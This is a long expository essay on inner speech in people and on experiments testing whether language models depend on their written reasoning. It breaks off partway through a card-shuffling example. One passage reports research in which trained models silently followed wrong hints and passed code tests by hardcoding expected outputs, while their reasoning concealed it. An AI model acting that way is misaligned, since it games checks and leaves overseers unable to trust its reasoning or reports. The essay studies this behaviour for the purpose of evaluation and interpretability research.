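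Critics reply that the two methods measure different things. One of the questionnaires asks people how often they talk to themselves in particular situations, on a scale from "never" to "very often". A man who always sings in the shower could truthfully answer "very often" about singing there, yet be singing at hardly any random moments of the day. Another questionnaire asks what portion of a person's experience is in words, but people don't seem to answer with a portion. In an earlier use of it, the average answers for the five common forms of experience ran from 35% to 69%, so they added up to more than 200%. The sampled frequencies add up to about 130%. A moment can include more than one form, but it looks as if people rate all five too highly, not just inner speech.

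The critics also think that the interviews may distort the reports. If a participant says she was talking to herself and an expert then asks her several times exactly what the words were, she may drop the claim because it was wrong, or because she can't supply the details and the expert seems doubtful. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised such worries in *Describing Inner Experience?*, the 2007 book in which he and Hurlburt debated the method. Training can't remove the problem, because participants might be learning to observe better or learning what their interviewers accept, and both would make their later reports more confident and consistent. Hurlburt and colleagues acknowledge that readers have to judge the interviewers' skill and trustworthiness for themselves.

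The interviews might also make people underreport inner speech. Interviewers don't explain the forms of experience in advance or ask directly whether the person was talking inwardly, and people tend to leave out what doesn't seem relevant. Someone describing a car crash, for example, rarely mentions that the road was dry unless asked.

The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but only very large distortions could turn 70% into less than 20%. More worryingly, the correlation between how much people reported talking to themselves on questionnaires and how much inner speech sampling found was close to zero. The samples were tiny, and with 12 people a result of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.57. But if the true correlation is near zero, researchers can't use a questionnaire to identify people with little inner speech in Hurlburt's sense.

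Sampling during silent reading shows another limit of the method. Brouwers and colleagues (2018), in *Pristine Inner Experience While Silent Reading*, beeped people as they read short stories and found inner narration of the text in only about 3% of the sampled moments, although many people would say that they hear or speak the words in their heads as they read. The participants were following a story, so they must have been processing language more or less continuously, nearly always without any experience of speaking the words. A low frequency of inner speech in Descriptive Experience Sampling can therefore show only that people are rarely aware of silently speaking, not that they aren't using language.

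### People who report little inner speech

If inner speech helps with a task, people who use less of it might be worse at that task. Nedergaard and Lupyan tested this with people chosen from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about habits such as silently talking themselves through problems. They compared 47 people from one end of the range, who reported a lot of inner speech, with 46 from the other end, who reported little. The groups were similar in age, gender and education, and everyone did four tasks on a computer.

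In the memory task, people saw five written words one after another and then typed them in order. The words in one set sounded alike but were spelled differently ("bought", "sort", "wart"), and those in another looked alike but sounded different ("rough", "cough", "dough"). The words in a control set neither looked nor sounded alike. In the rhyming task, people saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether their names rhymed. No words appeared on the screen, so they had to come up with the names and compare the sounds.

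The third task was a version of the switching experiments in which suppression had slowed people down. People added 3 to a series of numbers, subtracted 3 from them, or alternated between the two. When they alternated, a plus or minus sign showed the operation in one block and a colour showed it in another. In the last block, people had no cue and had to remember which operation they had just done.

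| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, of 5: control set | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| The same, words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| The same, words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct on rhymes with similar spellings | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct on rhymes with different spellings | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct on pairs that don't rhyme | 98.5% | 95.6% |
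| Time per sum when alternating without a cue | 2,679 ms | 2,710 ms |
| Correct when alternating without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

People who reported more inner speech remembered more words (p = 0.011) and judged rhymes more accurately (p = 0.005). They also judged rhymes slightly faster on average, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

In task switching, people with more and less inner speech did not differ reliably in speed (p = 0.81) or accuracy (p = 0.55). Compared with doing one operation throughout, alternating without a cue slowed people with more inner speech by about 272 milliseconds per sum, and people with less by about 268. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, since groups of this size can reliably detect only medium to large ones. It is also unclear how much this version of the task required people to cue themselves, because they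 were slower but more accurate with colour cues than with no cue.

The fourth task tested whether inner speech makes people see things in terms of named categories. People judged whether two black silhouettes were physically identical. They took longer to tell apart two cats or two dogs than a cat and a dog (923 against 843 milliseconds). If silently naming the animals causes this delay, it should be smaller in people with less inner speech. The delay was the same in both groups (p = 0.95). Either the effect doesn't come from language, or people decide too quickly for inner speech to affect the decision.

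Nedergaard and Lupyan asked everyone afterwards whether they had talked aloud during the tasks. In the memory task, 13 people with little inner speech and 10 with a lot said yes, and among them the two groups did about equally well. The same was true of rhyming, where nearly half of each group had named the pictures aloud. People seem to need speech for these tasks, but it seems to make little difference whether the speech is silent.

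The evidence for this attractive explanation is thin. People chose whether to talk aloud, so those who did may have been more motivated or different in other ways. The memory comparison also depends on 23 people, and the p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05 (0.031 for memory, and 0.028 and 0.025 for the two kinds of rhyme). Nedergaard and Lupyan themselves advise caution about results of this type. Randomly assigning people to talk aloud or keep quiet would provide much more convincing evidence.

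The people who reported less inner speech were probably not just less attentive or conscientious, because that should have made them worse at every task, and they did about as well as the other group on the sums and the silhouettes. Language background may have added to the difference in rhyming. Four of the 46 people in the group with less inner speech were not native speakers of English, compared with none in the other group, and a rhyming test in English would be harder for them. But four people probably couldn't produce the whole difference.

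Nedergaard and Lupyan also looked at whether people who did well on one task did well on others. Among people with less inner speech, memory for words correlated at 0.48 with accuracy on the harder rhymes. Similar correlations among people with more inner speech ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. They suggest that people with less inner speech rely on one mechanism for several tasks. But in groups this small, even the difference between 0.48 and 0.16 is not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

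### Does anyone have no inner speech at all?

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. They hoped a name would help researchers and people who recognize themselves in the description, as "aphantasia" has helped people who can't form mental images.

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, welcomes the study as an original contribution but denies that it shows anyone has no inner speech at all. Lind is right. People could enter the group with less inner speech by scoring 3.5 or below on a five-point scale, a cutoff above the midpoint, and Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many of them reported some inner speech. Because the study compares people with less and more inner speech, it can't show what happens when there is none.

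The memory results suggest that the people with less inner speech were turning written words into sounds. If they weren't, words that sound alike should have confused them less than other people. Nedergaard and Lupyan predicted this but found no reliable difference. Compared with the control set, people with less inner speech recalled 0.67 fewer words when the words sounded alike, and the others recalled 0.76 fewer. Some of the people with less inner speech were reading the words aloud, which would produce the same confusion, and the study had limited power to detect such a difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these people had no sound-based memory for words.

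Both sides appealed to Descriptive Experience Sampling, and in 2026 Hurlburt replied to both in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. He distinguishes validity from fidelity. Psychologists usually ask about validity when they measure a construct, something they infer but can't observe, such as intelligence. They check whether test scores correlate with other things the construct should affect. Fidelity is how accurately a description captures an experience someone had. Hurlburt holds that anendophasia is a phenomenon of experience, not a construct, and that sampling aims at fidelity.

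If Hurlburt is right, how well a person rhymes can't establish whether they lack inner speech. Finding out would require looking carefully at the person's experience, over many more than ten moments. This seems correct as long as "inner speech" means the experience of silently talking. But that experience may not be what helps people remember and rhyme. Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that their measurements can't distinguish people who produce less silent speech from people who produce it but are less aware of it. The silent readers show that such a gap between processing and awareness is possible.

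If questionnaires and sampling disagree about who has little inner speech, the people Nedergaard and Lupyan tested may not be the same kind of people as those who had no inner speech at any beep. Testing memory and rhyming in people whose experience interviewers had sampled at length would help settle this.

### What people can do after losing language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke in the left half of the brain. People with severe aphasia have lost far more than an inner voice, because they can't form or understand sentences, whether spoken or written. If thinking takes place in sentences, they should also be unable to think.

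Some people can still do arithmetic after losing much of their grammar. *Agrammatic but Numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) reports on three people who couldn't tell who did what to whom in sentences such as "The man chased the lion", which also make sense with the nouns swapped. With digits and symbols, all three could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could solve both 5 − 9 and 9 − 5, which, like the two versions of the sentence, differ only in order. They could also solve problems with brackets, in which one operation is nested inside another as clauses are nested in a sentence. They had some trouble with number *words*, so they evidently weren't doing the sums by silently reading them out.

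Varley and Siegal (2000) tested a man with severe aphasia on reasoning about cause and effect and about other people's false beliefs. He passed, though he could not produce or understand sentences that describe beliefs, such as "she thinks the keys are in the drawer". This agrees with Dungan and Saxe's finding that doing a verbal task at the same time disrupts reasoning about beliefs no more than doing an equally hard nonverbal task.

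In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that no form of thought that researchers have tested requires language, because some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, reason about causes and understand other minds. They also cite brain scans showing that the areas that respond strongly when healthy people read or hear sentences respond little when the same people do sums or logic puzzles. Finally, they point to people who speak fluently but reason poorly. They don't deny that language is useful for thinking in a broader sense, since people learn most of what they know from others.

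Published cases of people with aphasia who can still do arithmetic are strong evidence that human arithmetic doesn't require sentences, since even one such person is enough to show it. They are much weaker evidence about what people ordinarily do, because healthy people may still use language when they calculate. Many people with aphasia also have trouble with arithmetic, often because the damage extends beyond the language areas. The published cases are informative because those people lost language but kept arithmetic.

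Studies of groups give more reason to think that language matters. In *Is Problem Solving Dependent on Language?*, Baldo and colleagues (2005) gave stroke patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Patients with worse language did worse on the test. Visual and spatial skills had no significant link with performance, which makes it less likely that bigger strokes had simply damaged both language and card sorting. Healthy people also did worse on the test under articulatory suppression. The experiments with alternating sums would suggest this result, since the card test requires people to keep track of the current rule and switch to a new one.

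Lupyan and Mirman (2013) found that people with aphasia were close to normal at picking out things that share many features, such as farm animals, but worse at picking out things that share a single feature, such as being green. Lupyan and Mirman think that a label helps people focus on one feature and ignore the rest. On that view, language supports some kinds of categorization but isn't required for categorization in general.

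A further reply is that these patients had used language for decades before they lost it. They might have needed it to learn arithmetic or to grasp what a false belief is, and kept the ability afterwards. Some evidence supports this in the case of beliefs. Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up using an early form of a new sign language, with few signs for thinking and believing. These adults did worse on false-belief tasks than younger people who had learned a richer form of the language. When tested again about two years later, the adults had learned more of those signs and did better on the tasks. The groups were small, but the order of events suggests that language helped the adults acquire an ability that people with aphasia can apparently keep without it.

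People can also lose speech without losing all inner speech. Geva and colleagues (2011) tested people with aphasia on silent judgments about the sounds of words, such as whether two words rhyme, and found that some did better silently than aloud. This possibility matters less for patients who can't understand sentences, since they are unlikely to think in sentences they couldn't follow. But many of them still know some single words. In the switching experiments, people seem to need only a word such as "minus", so even severe aphasia may leave a person with enough language to switch tasks.

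### Sudden blocking and long-standing absence

The evidence on task switching seems to conflict. In every such experiment the Nedergaard review counted, people got worse at alternating between adding and subtracting when experimenters stopped them from talking to themselves. Yet people who report little inner speech alternate about as well as everyone else.

The simplest explanation is that people with little inner speech have another way to remember what comes next. University of Copenhagen (2024) quotes Nedergaard as saying that some participants tapped with the index finger for one operation and the middle finger for the other. The taps would remind them which operation to do, as a silent "minus" or a printed minus sign would. Talking aloud would also work, but it can't be the main explanation, because only 13 of the 46 people with less inner speech said they had talked aloud during the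 sums, compared with 20 of the 47 with more.

Unlike people with little inner speech, people who suddenly have to repeat "the" have relied on silent words for years and get no time to practise another method. Their drop in performance is good evidence that they were using words for the task, but poor evidence that the task can't be done another way. The good performance of people with little inner speech is evidence that another way exists, but it doesn't show that other people weren't using words. There is a similar difference between a language model that suddenly has to answer without its written reasoning and one that developers have trained to work without it.

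Rhyming is different because inner speech has no obvious substitute there. To judge whether "drawer" rhymes with "door", a person needs the sounds of the words, and tapping a finger doesn't provide them. This may be why people with less inner speech did worse at rhyming unless they spoke aloud. If so, people who have long lacked inner speech are most likely to manage a task when they can get the same information another way.

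The conflict may have more mundane explanations. People with less inner speech may have used it during the sums without being aware of it, or may use it only when a task calls for it. Nedergaard and Lupyan raise the second possibility. Suppression may also harm switching partly because repeating a word is distracting, though the comparisons with foot tapping make it unlikely that distraction explains all of the harm.

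One experiment could separate most of these explanations by having people with little inner speech alternate between adding and subtracting while they repeat a word. If they are silently saying "minus" without noticing, repeating the word should slow them down as much as it slows other people. If they use another method, it should slow them down less. If they keep track with their fingers, the usual control task of tapping a steady rhythm with a finger should slow them down instead.

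## What do the human experiments require of a fair test on a model?

In the false-belief experiments, language seemed essential until Dungan and Saxe compared the verbal task with an equally demanding nonverbal one. Tests on language models can mislead in the same way. Deleting a model's written reasoning removes the words, but it also removes hundreds of forward passes and leaves a text unlike most of the model's training text. Any of these changes could lower accuracy.

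### Five requirements

1. Include a control that matches the reasoning in length but not in content. People tapped a foot so that experimenters could subtract the cost of doing any second task. For a model, the closest equivalent is filler, with as many tokens as the reasoning it replaces. Filler keeps the extra forward passes and drops the information.

2. Check that the model didn't reason. An experimenter can hear when someone stops repeating "the" at a difficult moment. A model may write out its working even when the prompt asks for none, so a forced answer is safer than a requested one. With commercial models this is hard to check. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic charge users for reasoning tokens without showing them. The number of tokens on the bill may then be the only sign that a model reasoned.

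3. Supply the missing intermediate result in one condition. Printed plus and minus signs did the same for people under suppression, by replacing the silent reminder. If one number from a model's reasoning restores its accuracy, the model needed that number and perhaps not the sentences around it.

4. Use problems of varying difficulty. A model may get every easy problem right and every very hard one wrong, with or without its reasoning, and in both cases the reasoning will seem to make no difference. The experimenter should judge difficulty by the problem, for instance by how many steps depend on earlier ones, and not by how much the model writes. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a model trained on complicated mazes that failed when there were no walls at all. It often wrote extremely long reasoning for these trivial problems.

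5. Distinguish between taking the text away at test time and training a model without it. As with people, suddenly losing a method is different from having learned to manage without it. If accuracy drops with forced answers, this model, as trained, does better when it can write. A model with the same layers and different training might not need to.

It also helps to include problems that shouldn't need written reasoning. Lupyan (2009) found that verbal interference made people worse at grouping things by a perceptual property but not at grouping things that go together by theme. A visuospatial second task didn't produce this pattern, so general distraction is an unlikely explanation. For a model, simple factual questions could serve the same purpose as the thematic grouping. If filler lowers accuracy on those too, the strange format is probably causing the drop.

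Barez and colleagues have a similar worry about experiments that delete or reword single steps. The model's answer may change only because the edited reasoning is so unlike anything it would write, rather than because the step mattered, and they consider telling these two explanations apart an open challenge. A partial remedy would be to also make a harmless edit, such as rewording a step without changing its meaning, and measure how much that changes the answer.

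The fifth requirement matters for a result in *Beyond Semantics* (2026), in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models on mazes. Each maze was paired with a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and with the path the algorithm found. For some models, the records came from other mazes and so had nothing to do with the problem. These models found paths about as well as the others, and did better on kinds of maze that weren't in the training data. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records.

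So training can produce a model that does well while writing irrelevant text. This doesn't show that the models trained on correct records were ignoring them. To test that, an experimenter would have to take a model trained on correct records and swap the records at test time.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 1,000 problems like this one: A shop has 47 boxes of 38 pens each and sells 259 pens. How many pens are left? The key intermediate result is 47 × 38 = 1,786, and the answer is 1,786 − 259 = 1,527. The percentages below are hypothetical.

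| Condition | What the model has to work with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | The question and whatever it writes | 90% |
| Forced answer | The question only | 40% |
| Filler, then a forced answer | The question and a row of dots as long as its reasoning | 48% |
| Corrupted reasoning | Its own reasoning up to the product, with 1,786 changed to 1,796, after which it continues writing | 30% |
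| Result supplied, then a forced answer | The question and "47 × 38 = 1,786" | 80% |

The model scores 50 points higher when it writes out its reasoning than when it is forced to answer without it. This difference measures how much the model needs written reasoning in practice on these problems. It doesn't show what about writing helped, or that the problems are too long for any model of this design to solve without writing. It also doesn't show that the text produced the answer to any particular problem. The model got 400 problems right without writing, so when it did write, its reasoning may not have affected its answers to those.

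The model recovers 8 of the 50 points when given filler, extra tokens that carry no information. Even if filler had recovered nothing, extra forward passes might still help the model when it reasons normally, because it may never have learned to calculate while processing a row of dots.

The other 42 points are an estimate of what the content adds. Even so, the content might not be helping as arithmetic. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that reasoning may work as a learned addition to the prompt. If T is the task and PA the added text, all that matters is that

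P(correct answer given T + PA) > P(correct answer given T),

and the added text needn't make sense to a person. It might just make the problem look more like those the model trained on.

The corrupted condition can test this idea. Suppose the model answers 1,537 to the problem about pens, which is 1,796 − 259, and makes the corresponding mistake on 55% of all the problems. Text that only made the problem look familiar wouldn't lead to that wrong number, so the model must have subtracted from 1,796.

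But following an error doesn't show that the model needed the text. The model got 40% right with forced answers and only 30% with corrupted reasoning, so it can solve at least 100 problems from the question alone that it gets wrong when its text contains an error. The 30% it still got right doesn't show that it didn't use the text on those problems, because it may have noticed the wrong product and corrected it in writing.

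Supplying the product raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, so a single number restores 40 of the 50 lost points. The rest of the reasoning may still matter, because the model may need it to get that number. This condition also gives the model more help than a printed minus sign gave people, since the sign only reminded them what to do, while "1,786" is the result of the multiplication. The experimenter should therefore also make the model answer 47 × 38 by itself, immediately. If the model gets nearly all such products right, it can multiply without writing out the steps and has trouble only with then using the result.

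Suppose the experimenter then tries easier problems, such as 7 boxes of 8 pens with 5 sold. The model gets 99% right with its own reasoning, 98% with forced answers and 60% with corrupted reasoning. It is almost as accurate without the written reasoning, but corrupting that reasoning often changes its answer. From the forced answers alone, the experimenter would have concluded that the reasoning had no effect on the answers.

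### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. Jia and colleagues work with probabilities instead. Writing P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they define three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so little doubt about the answer remains once the reasoning is known.
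- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so once the reasoning is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates this.
- Necessity: disturbing C changes A.

Reasoning that ends with "1,786 − 259 = 1,527" is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can tell what the answer will be. It would still be sufficient if the model had worked out 1,527 directly from the question.

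To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues use a separate reference model, which avoids having a model judge its own text. For completeness and necessity, one method is to block the answer's access to part of the text and see how far its probabilities move:

- direct effect of the prompt = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))
- necessity of the reasoning = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows the more they differ. The other method calculates how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. The reasoning's share of the total sensitivity measures necessity, and the prompt's share measures the prompt's direct effect.

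The blocking measure of necessity unexpectedly ranked Qwen3-8B below the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, possibly because a hint in the prompt had changed the answer to every question in the comparison. A model that can copy the hint from the prompt loses little when it can't access its reasoning, even if it normally uses that reasoning.

Sufficiency and the sensitivity measures gave the expected order, and Jia and colleagues treat the sensitivity measures as their main ones. This is weak support, because with only two models, an unrelated measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The two sensitivity scores and the share on the answer itself also add up to 1, so when one sensitivity score rises, the other falls by nearly the same amount. Longer reasoning also scores higher on necessity simply because it has more tokens. If every token mattered equally, 300 tokens of reasoning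 after a 100-token prompt would score about 0.75, and 900 tokens would score about 0.9. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

The training experiments by Jia and colleagues are more informative. They trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the guessed number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared how much each change moved the answer. The comparison is well matched because the edit is the same in both places. As ordinary training went on, changing the prompt came to move the answer more than changing the reasoning did. The researchers also tried four modified training methods, designed to discourage the model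 from taking its answer directly from the prompt. With three of them, changing the reasoning moved the answer about as much as changing the prompt, or more.

The modified methods didn't always stop the model from taking shortcuts. Models trained to repair faulty code learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs, and under every method they passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Their reasoning almost never revealed this after ordinary training, but revealed it much more often after three of the modified methods. In a third experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints. When wrong hints appeared later, it followed them about equally often after ordinary training and after one of the modified methods, but the hints stayed visible in its reasoning only after the modified method.

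How much a model relies on its text therefore depends partly on how developers trained it. A result for one model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Repeating "the" occupies a speech-production system that people also need for other tasks. Filler doesn't occupy anything comparable in a model and may even give it more computation. In the human experiments, subtracting the drop in performance caused by tapping removes the effect of distraction. But when filler makes a model more accurate, subtracting that gain removes part of the benefit of writing. In the invented example, writing adds 50 points in total, and 42 is a reasonable estimate of what the content adds.

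People also have other kinds of memory to fall back on, so someone who can't talk silently can still picture a room or keep track on their fingers. A model carries its work forward only through the tokens and the stored activations, which are the numbers its layers computed for each earlier token. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) note in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that any model could take over another model's conversation from the transcript and continue as if it had been there all along. A correct forced answer is therefore more conclusive than a correct answer under suppression. It shows that the model can do without the text, whereas the person may have used a substitute or even talked silently after all.

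The stored activations for a written "13" depend on everything before it, so they can hold information that a reader can't see in "13". Replacing the text normally replaces the activations too, so an experimenter can't tell which of them mattered. The blocking method used by Jia and colleagues stops the answer from drawing on the prompt directly, but the model has already processed the reasoning tokens with access to the prompt. A hint could therefore reach the answer through those tokens' activations without appearing in the written reasoning.

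Experience sampling has no real counterpart in tests on models. Hurlburt's figures describe how often people experience inner speech, not how often it affects what they do. A model's written reasoning is there in full even if it has no effect on the answer, so counting how often it appears can't show that it has one. If changing a number in the reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning had an effect, whether or not the model experienced anything.

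### Should researchers use human terms for this text?

Kambhampati and colleagues think that calling the text a model writes before its answer "thoughts" or "reasoning traces" misleads researchers and users, and they prefer "intermediate tokens". Models learn from human writing, so they may write "hmm" and "aha" where a person would, even if the words don't serve the same purpose. A person who says "aha" has usually just realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no internal state that could change in this way, because its next forward pass differs only in having one more token to process.

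This argument is too strong, because the pass that produced "aha" did a lot of computation on the text before it, and later passes can use the results. The word might mark the point where the model detected a mistake, or it might mark nothing. An experimenter could test this by deleting the word or inserting it elsewhere and checking whether the model changes its approach.

Their worry about users has better support. In a study by the same group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

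Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the dispute and questions whether these traces are necessarily "either meaningful or causal". The evidence from Kambhampati and colleagues is mostly about meaning. Their models often reached correct answers after steps that didn't logically lead there, so convincing steps are not a good reason to trust an answer. But a model can depend on a step that is wrong, as the invented model did when it subtracted from 1,796. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that writing the tokens improves accuracy, and they say their criticism doesn't apply to research into how the tokens help.

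Comșa and Shanahan are more willing to use human terms. They write that the hidden reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 is reminiscent of what people report when they reflect on their own thoughts and feelings. This is a brief remark in a paper about introspection, and they accept the word "introspection" only when a model's report has a causal link to what it describes. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro how it had written a poem about elephants, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They attribute this claim to imitation of human reports.

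Comșa and Shanahan reached a different verdict when they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model wrote a sentence, considered how unusual it was, and concluded that its temperature was high or low. Although the model wasn't always right, the setting had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the conclusion, so they count this as a minimal form of introspection, presumably without conscious experience.

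Here the text clearly contributes to the model's conclusion, because the model has no direct access to the setting and can detect it only from what it has written. The likeness to inner speech is weaker, because anyone else could read the same odd sentence and draw the same conclusion, and because most of the inner speech that Hurlburt and colleagues describe consists of passing remarks rather than inferences.

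Barez and colleagues use human cases mainly as a warning. They cite studies of split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres can't communicate normally. The hemisphere that controls language would make up explanations for actions the other had started, without knowing the real cause. A model might likewise give one simple explanation for many computations that ran in parallel. Barez and colleagues call this analogy speculative and say they aren't claiming that models think like people. The analogy fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which it gave after answering, better than it fits written reasoning, which comes before the answer and can affect it.

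Researchers can borrow the designs of the human experiments without settling whether a model's written reasoning is thought, imitation or gibberish. In each case, they need a control of equal length for the text they delete. Similarities between models and people are much weaker evidence than experiments of this kind. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues compared how much effort problems took people with how many tokens reasoning models wrote, and concluded that the effort of thinking was similar in both. Vankov and colleagues replied in 2026 that such correlations can't show that models and people reason alike.

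## How much worse do models do when they must answer without written reasoning?

The most direct way to measure how much a model needs its written reasoning is to remove it and count the extra mistakes. Researchers have usually done this by asking the model for the answer alone, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented this.

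### Asking for a bare answer and forcing one

Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models the same questions in three conditions:

- Chain-of-thought: the prompt told the model to think step by step.
- Requested answer: the prompt told the model to give only the final answer, without any working.
- Forced answer: the prompt was the same as for a requested answer, but the experimenters wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

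One question asks what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When the prompt requested only the answer, a Qwen model still wrote 84 tokens explaining the rule for dividing by a fraction before correctly giving 3/2. When the experimenters wrote the start of its reply, the model answered "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier.

Ariel and colleagues call an answer long if it runs past 16 tokens. On average, the models gave long answers to 43% of the questions in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH-500 (competition level), and to 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. On GSM8K, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even with the instruction "Do not show any working under any circumstances" in the prompt, a third of the answers were long.

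A long answer may only repeat the question, so Ariel and colleagues had another language model read a sample of the answers. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but almost never in the short ones. Roughly a quarter of all answers on GSM8K (0.43 × 0.63 ≈ 0.27) therefore contained reasoning that the prompt had told the models to leave out.

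This reasoning made the models more accurate. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues also tried four wordings of the request for an answer, which changed how often the models reasoned. In every model whose share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points, requested answers became more accurate as that share rose, while the accuracy of forced answers stayed flat.

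Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate model in the study. With its built-in reasoning mode switched off, it still gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Its accuracy with chain-of-thought was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. An experimenter who used only requested answers would have concluded that the model hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

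If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The formula works fairly well for mathematics. It failed on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, because the answers there are often long names and length is a poor sign of reasoning.

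Psychologists have the same problem when a participant told to keep repeating "the" stops at a difficult moment. The models also broke the rule more often on harder questions. On both sets of mathematics problems, the odds of a long answer rose by 11% for every 10-point increase in difficulty, measured by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong. Lapses are easier to detect in a model because the experimenter can measure the length of each reply. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so outside researchers can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by writing the start of the reply themselves.

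A finding can also reverse if models reason when told not to. Ariel and colleagues put five solved examples, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K question. With the examples, accuracy fell by 5.67 points when models were asked to answer without reasoning, but rose by 2.87 points when they were forced to. The examples also cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0% when models were only asked, so they probably helped the models a little while stopping them from reasoning when they weren't supposed to.

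*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in larger models. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit inferences in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Across six models, telling the model to answer directly without any reasoning reduced this share from 99.7% to 62.0%. Accuracy also fell by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely. The full benefit of written reasoning must be larger than that, since most of the replies still contained some.

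### What forcing may disturb

Starting a model's reply and cutting it short ensures that it answers without written reasoning, but can also affect its answers in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 36.2% of MATH-500 right when asked for a bare answer and 50.7% when forced to give one. It rarely wrote out any working even when only asked, so something else about having its reply started raised its score.

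Forcing a model to answer without written reasoning more often risks making it look worse than it is. On BIG-Bench Hard, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash often gave its forced answer in an unexpected format, for example by writing out an option's text instead of its letter. When only answers in the required format counted, 19.8% of its forced answers were correct and chain-of-thought added 69.1 points. When correct answers in any format counted, 65.8% were correct and chain-of-thought added 26.4 points, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from formatting.

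The same caution applies to the largest losses Lei and colleagues report. They started the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an opening bracket, and compared the results with ordinary replies given with the reasoning mode off. Accuracy fell by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open-ended ones. But they scored only the first bracketed answer, and some models left the bracket empty, reasoned inside it, or gave a wrong answer and then corrected it. Some of the 51-point loss must come from such replies.

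These figures also don't show that open-ended questions need more reasoning because of their form. The open-ended questions were all mathematics, while most of the yes/no questions were about facts. Accuracy on yes/no questions also has less room to fall, because guessing gets half of them right. Lei and colleagues varied only the form in another experiment, rewriting the same numerical questions three ways for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model wrote out inferences for 37% of the yes/no versions, 87% of the multiple-choice versions and 90% of the open-ended ones. The form of a question therefore affects how often the model reasons in writing, but the experiment doesn't show whether it affects how much the model needs to.

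Chain-of-thought adds little on HotpotQA, so it helps test whether the strange format confuses the models. Forced answers did no worse than requested ones, with median accuracies across the 29 models of 55.9% and 53.9% respectively, counting correct answers in any format. The large losses on mathematics are therefore probably due mostly to the missing reasoning.

### Why some problems should need steps

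Theorists have worked out which kinds of problem a model can't solve in a single forward pass once the problem is long enough. Take five cards in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions for rearranging them:

1. Swap the first two cards: B A C D E.
2. Move the last card to the front: E B A C D.
3. Swap the first two cards: B E A C D.

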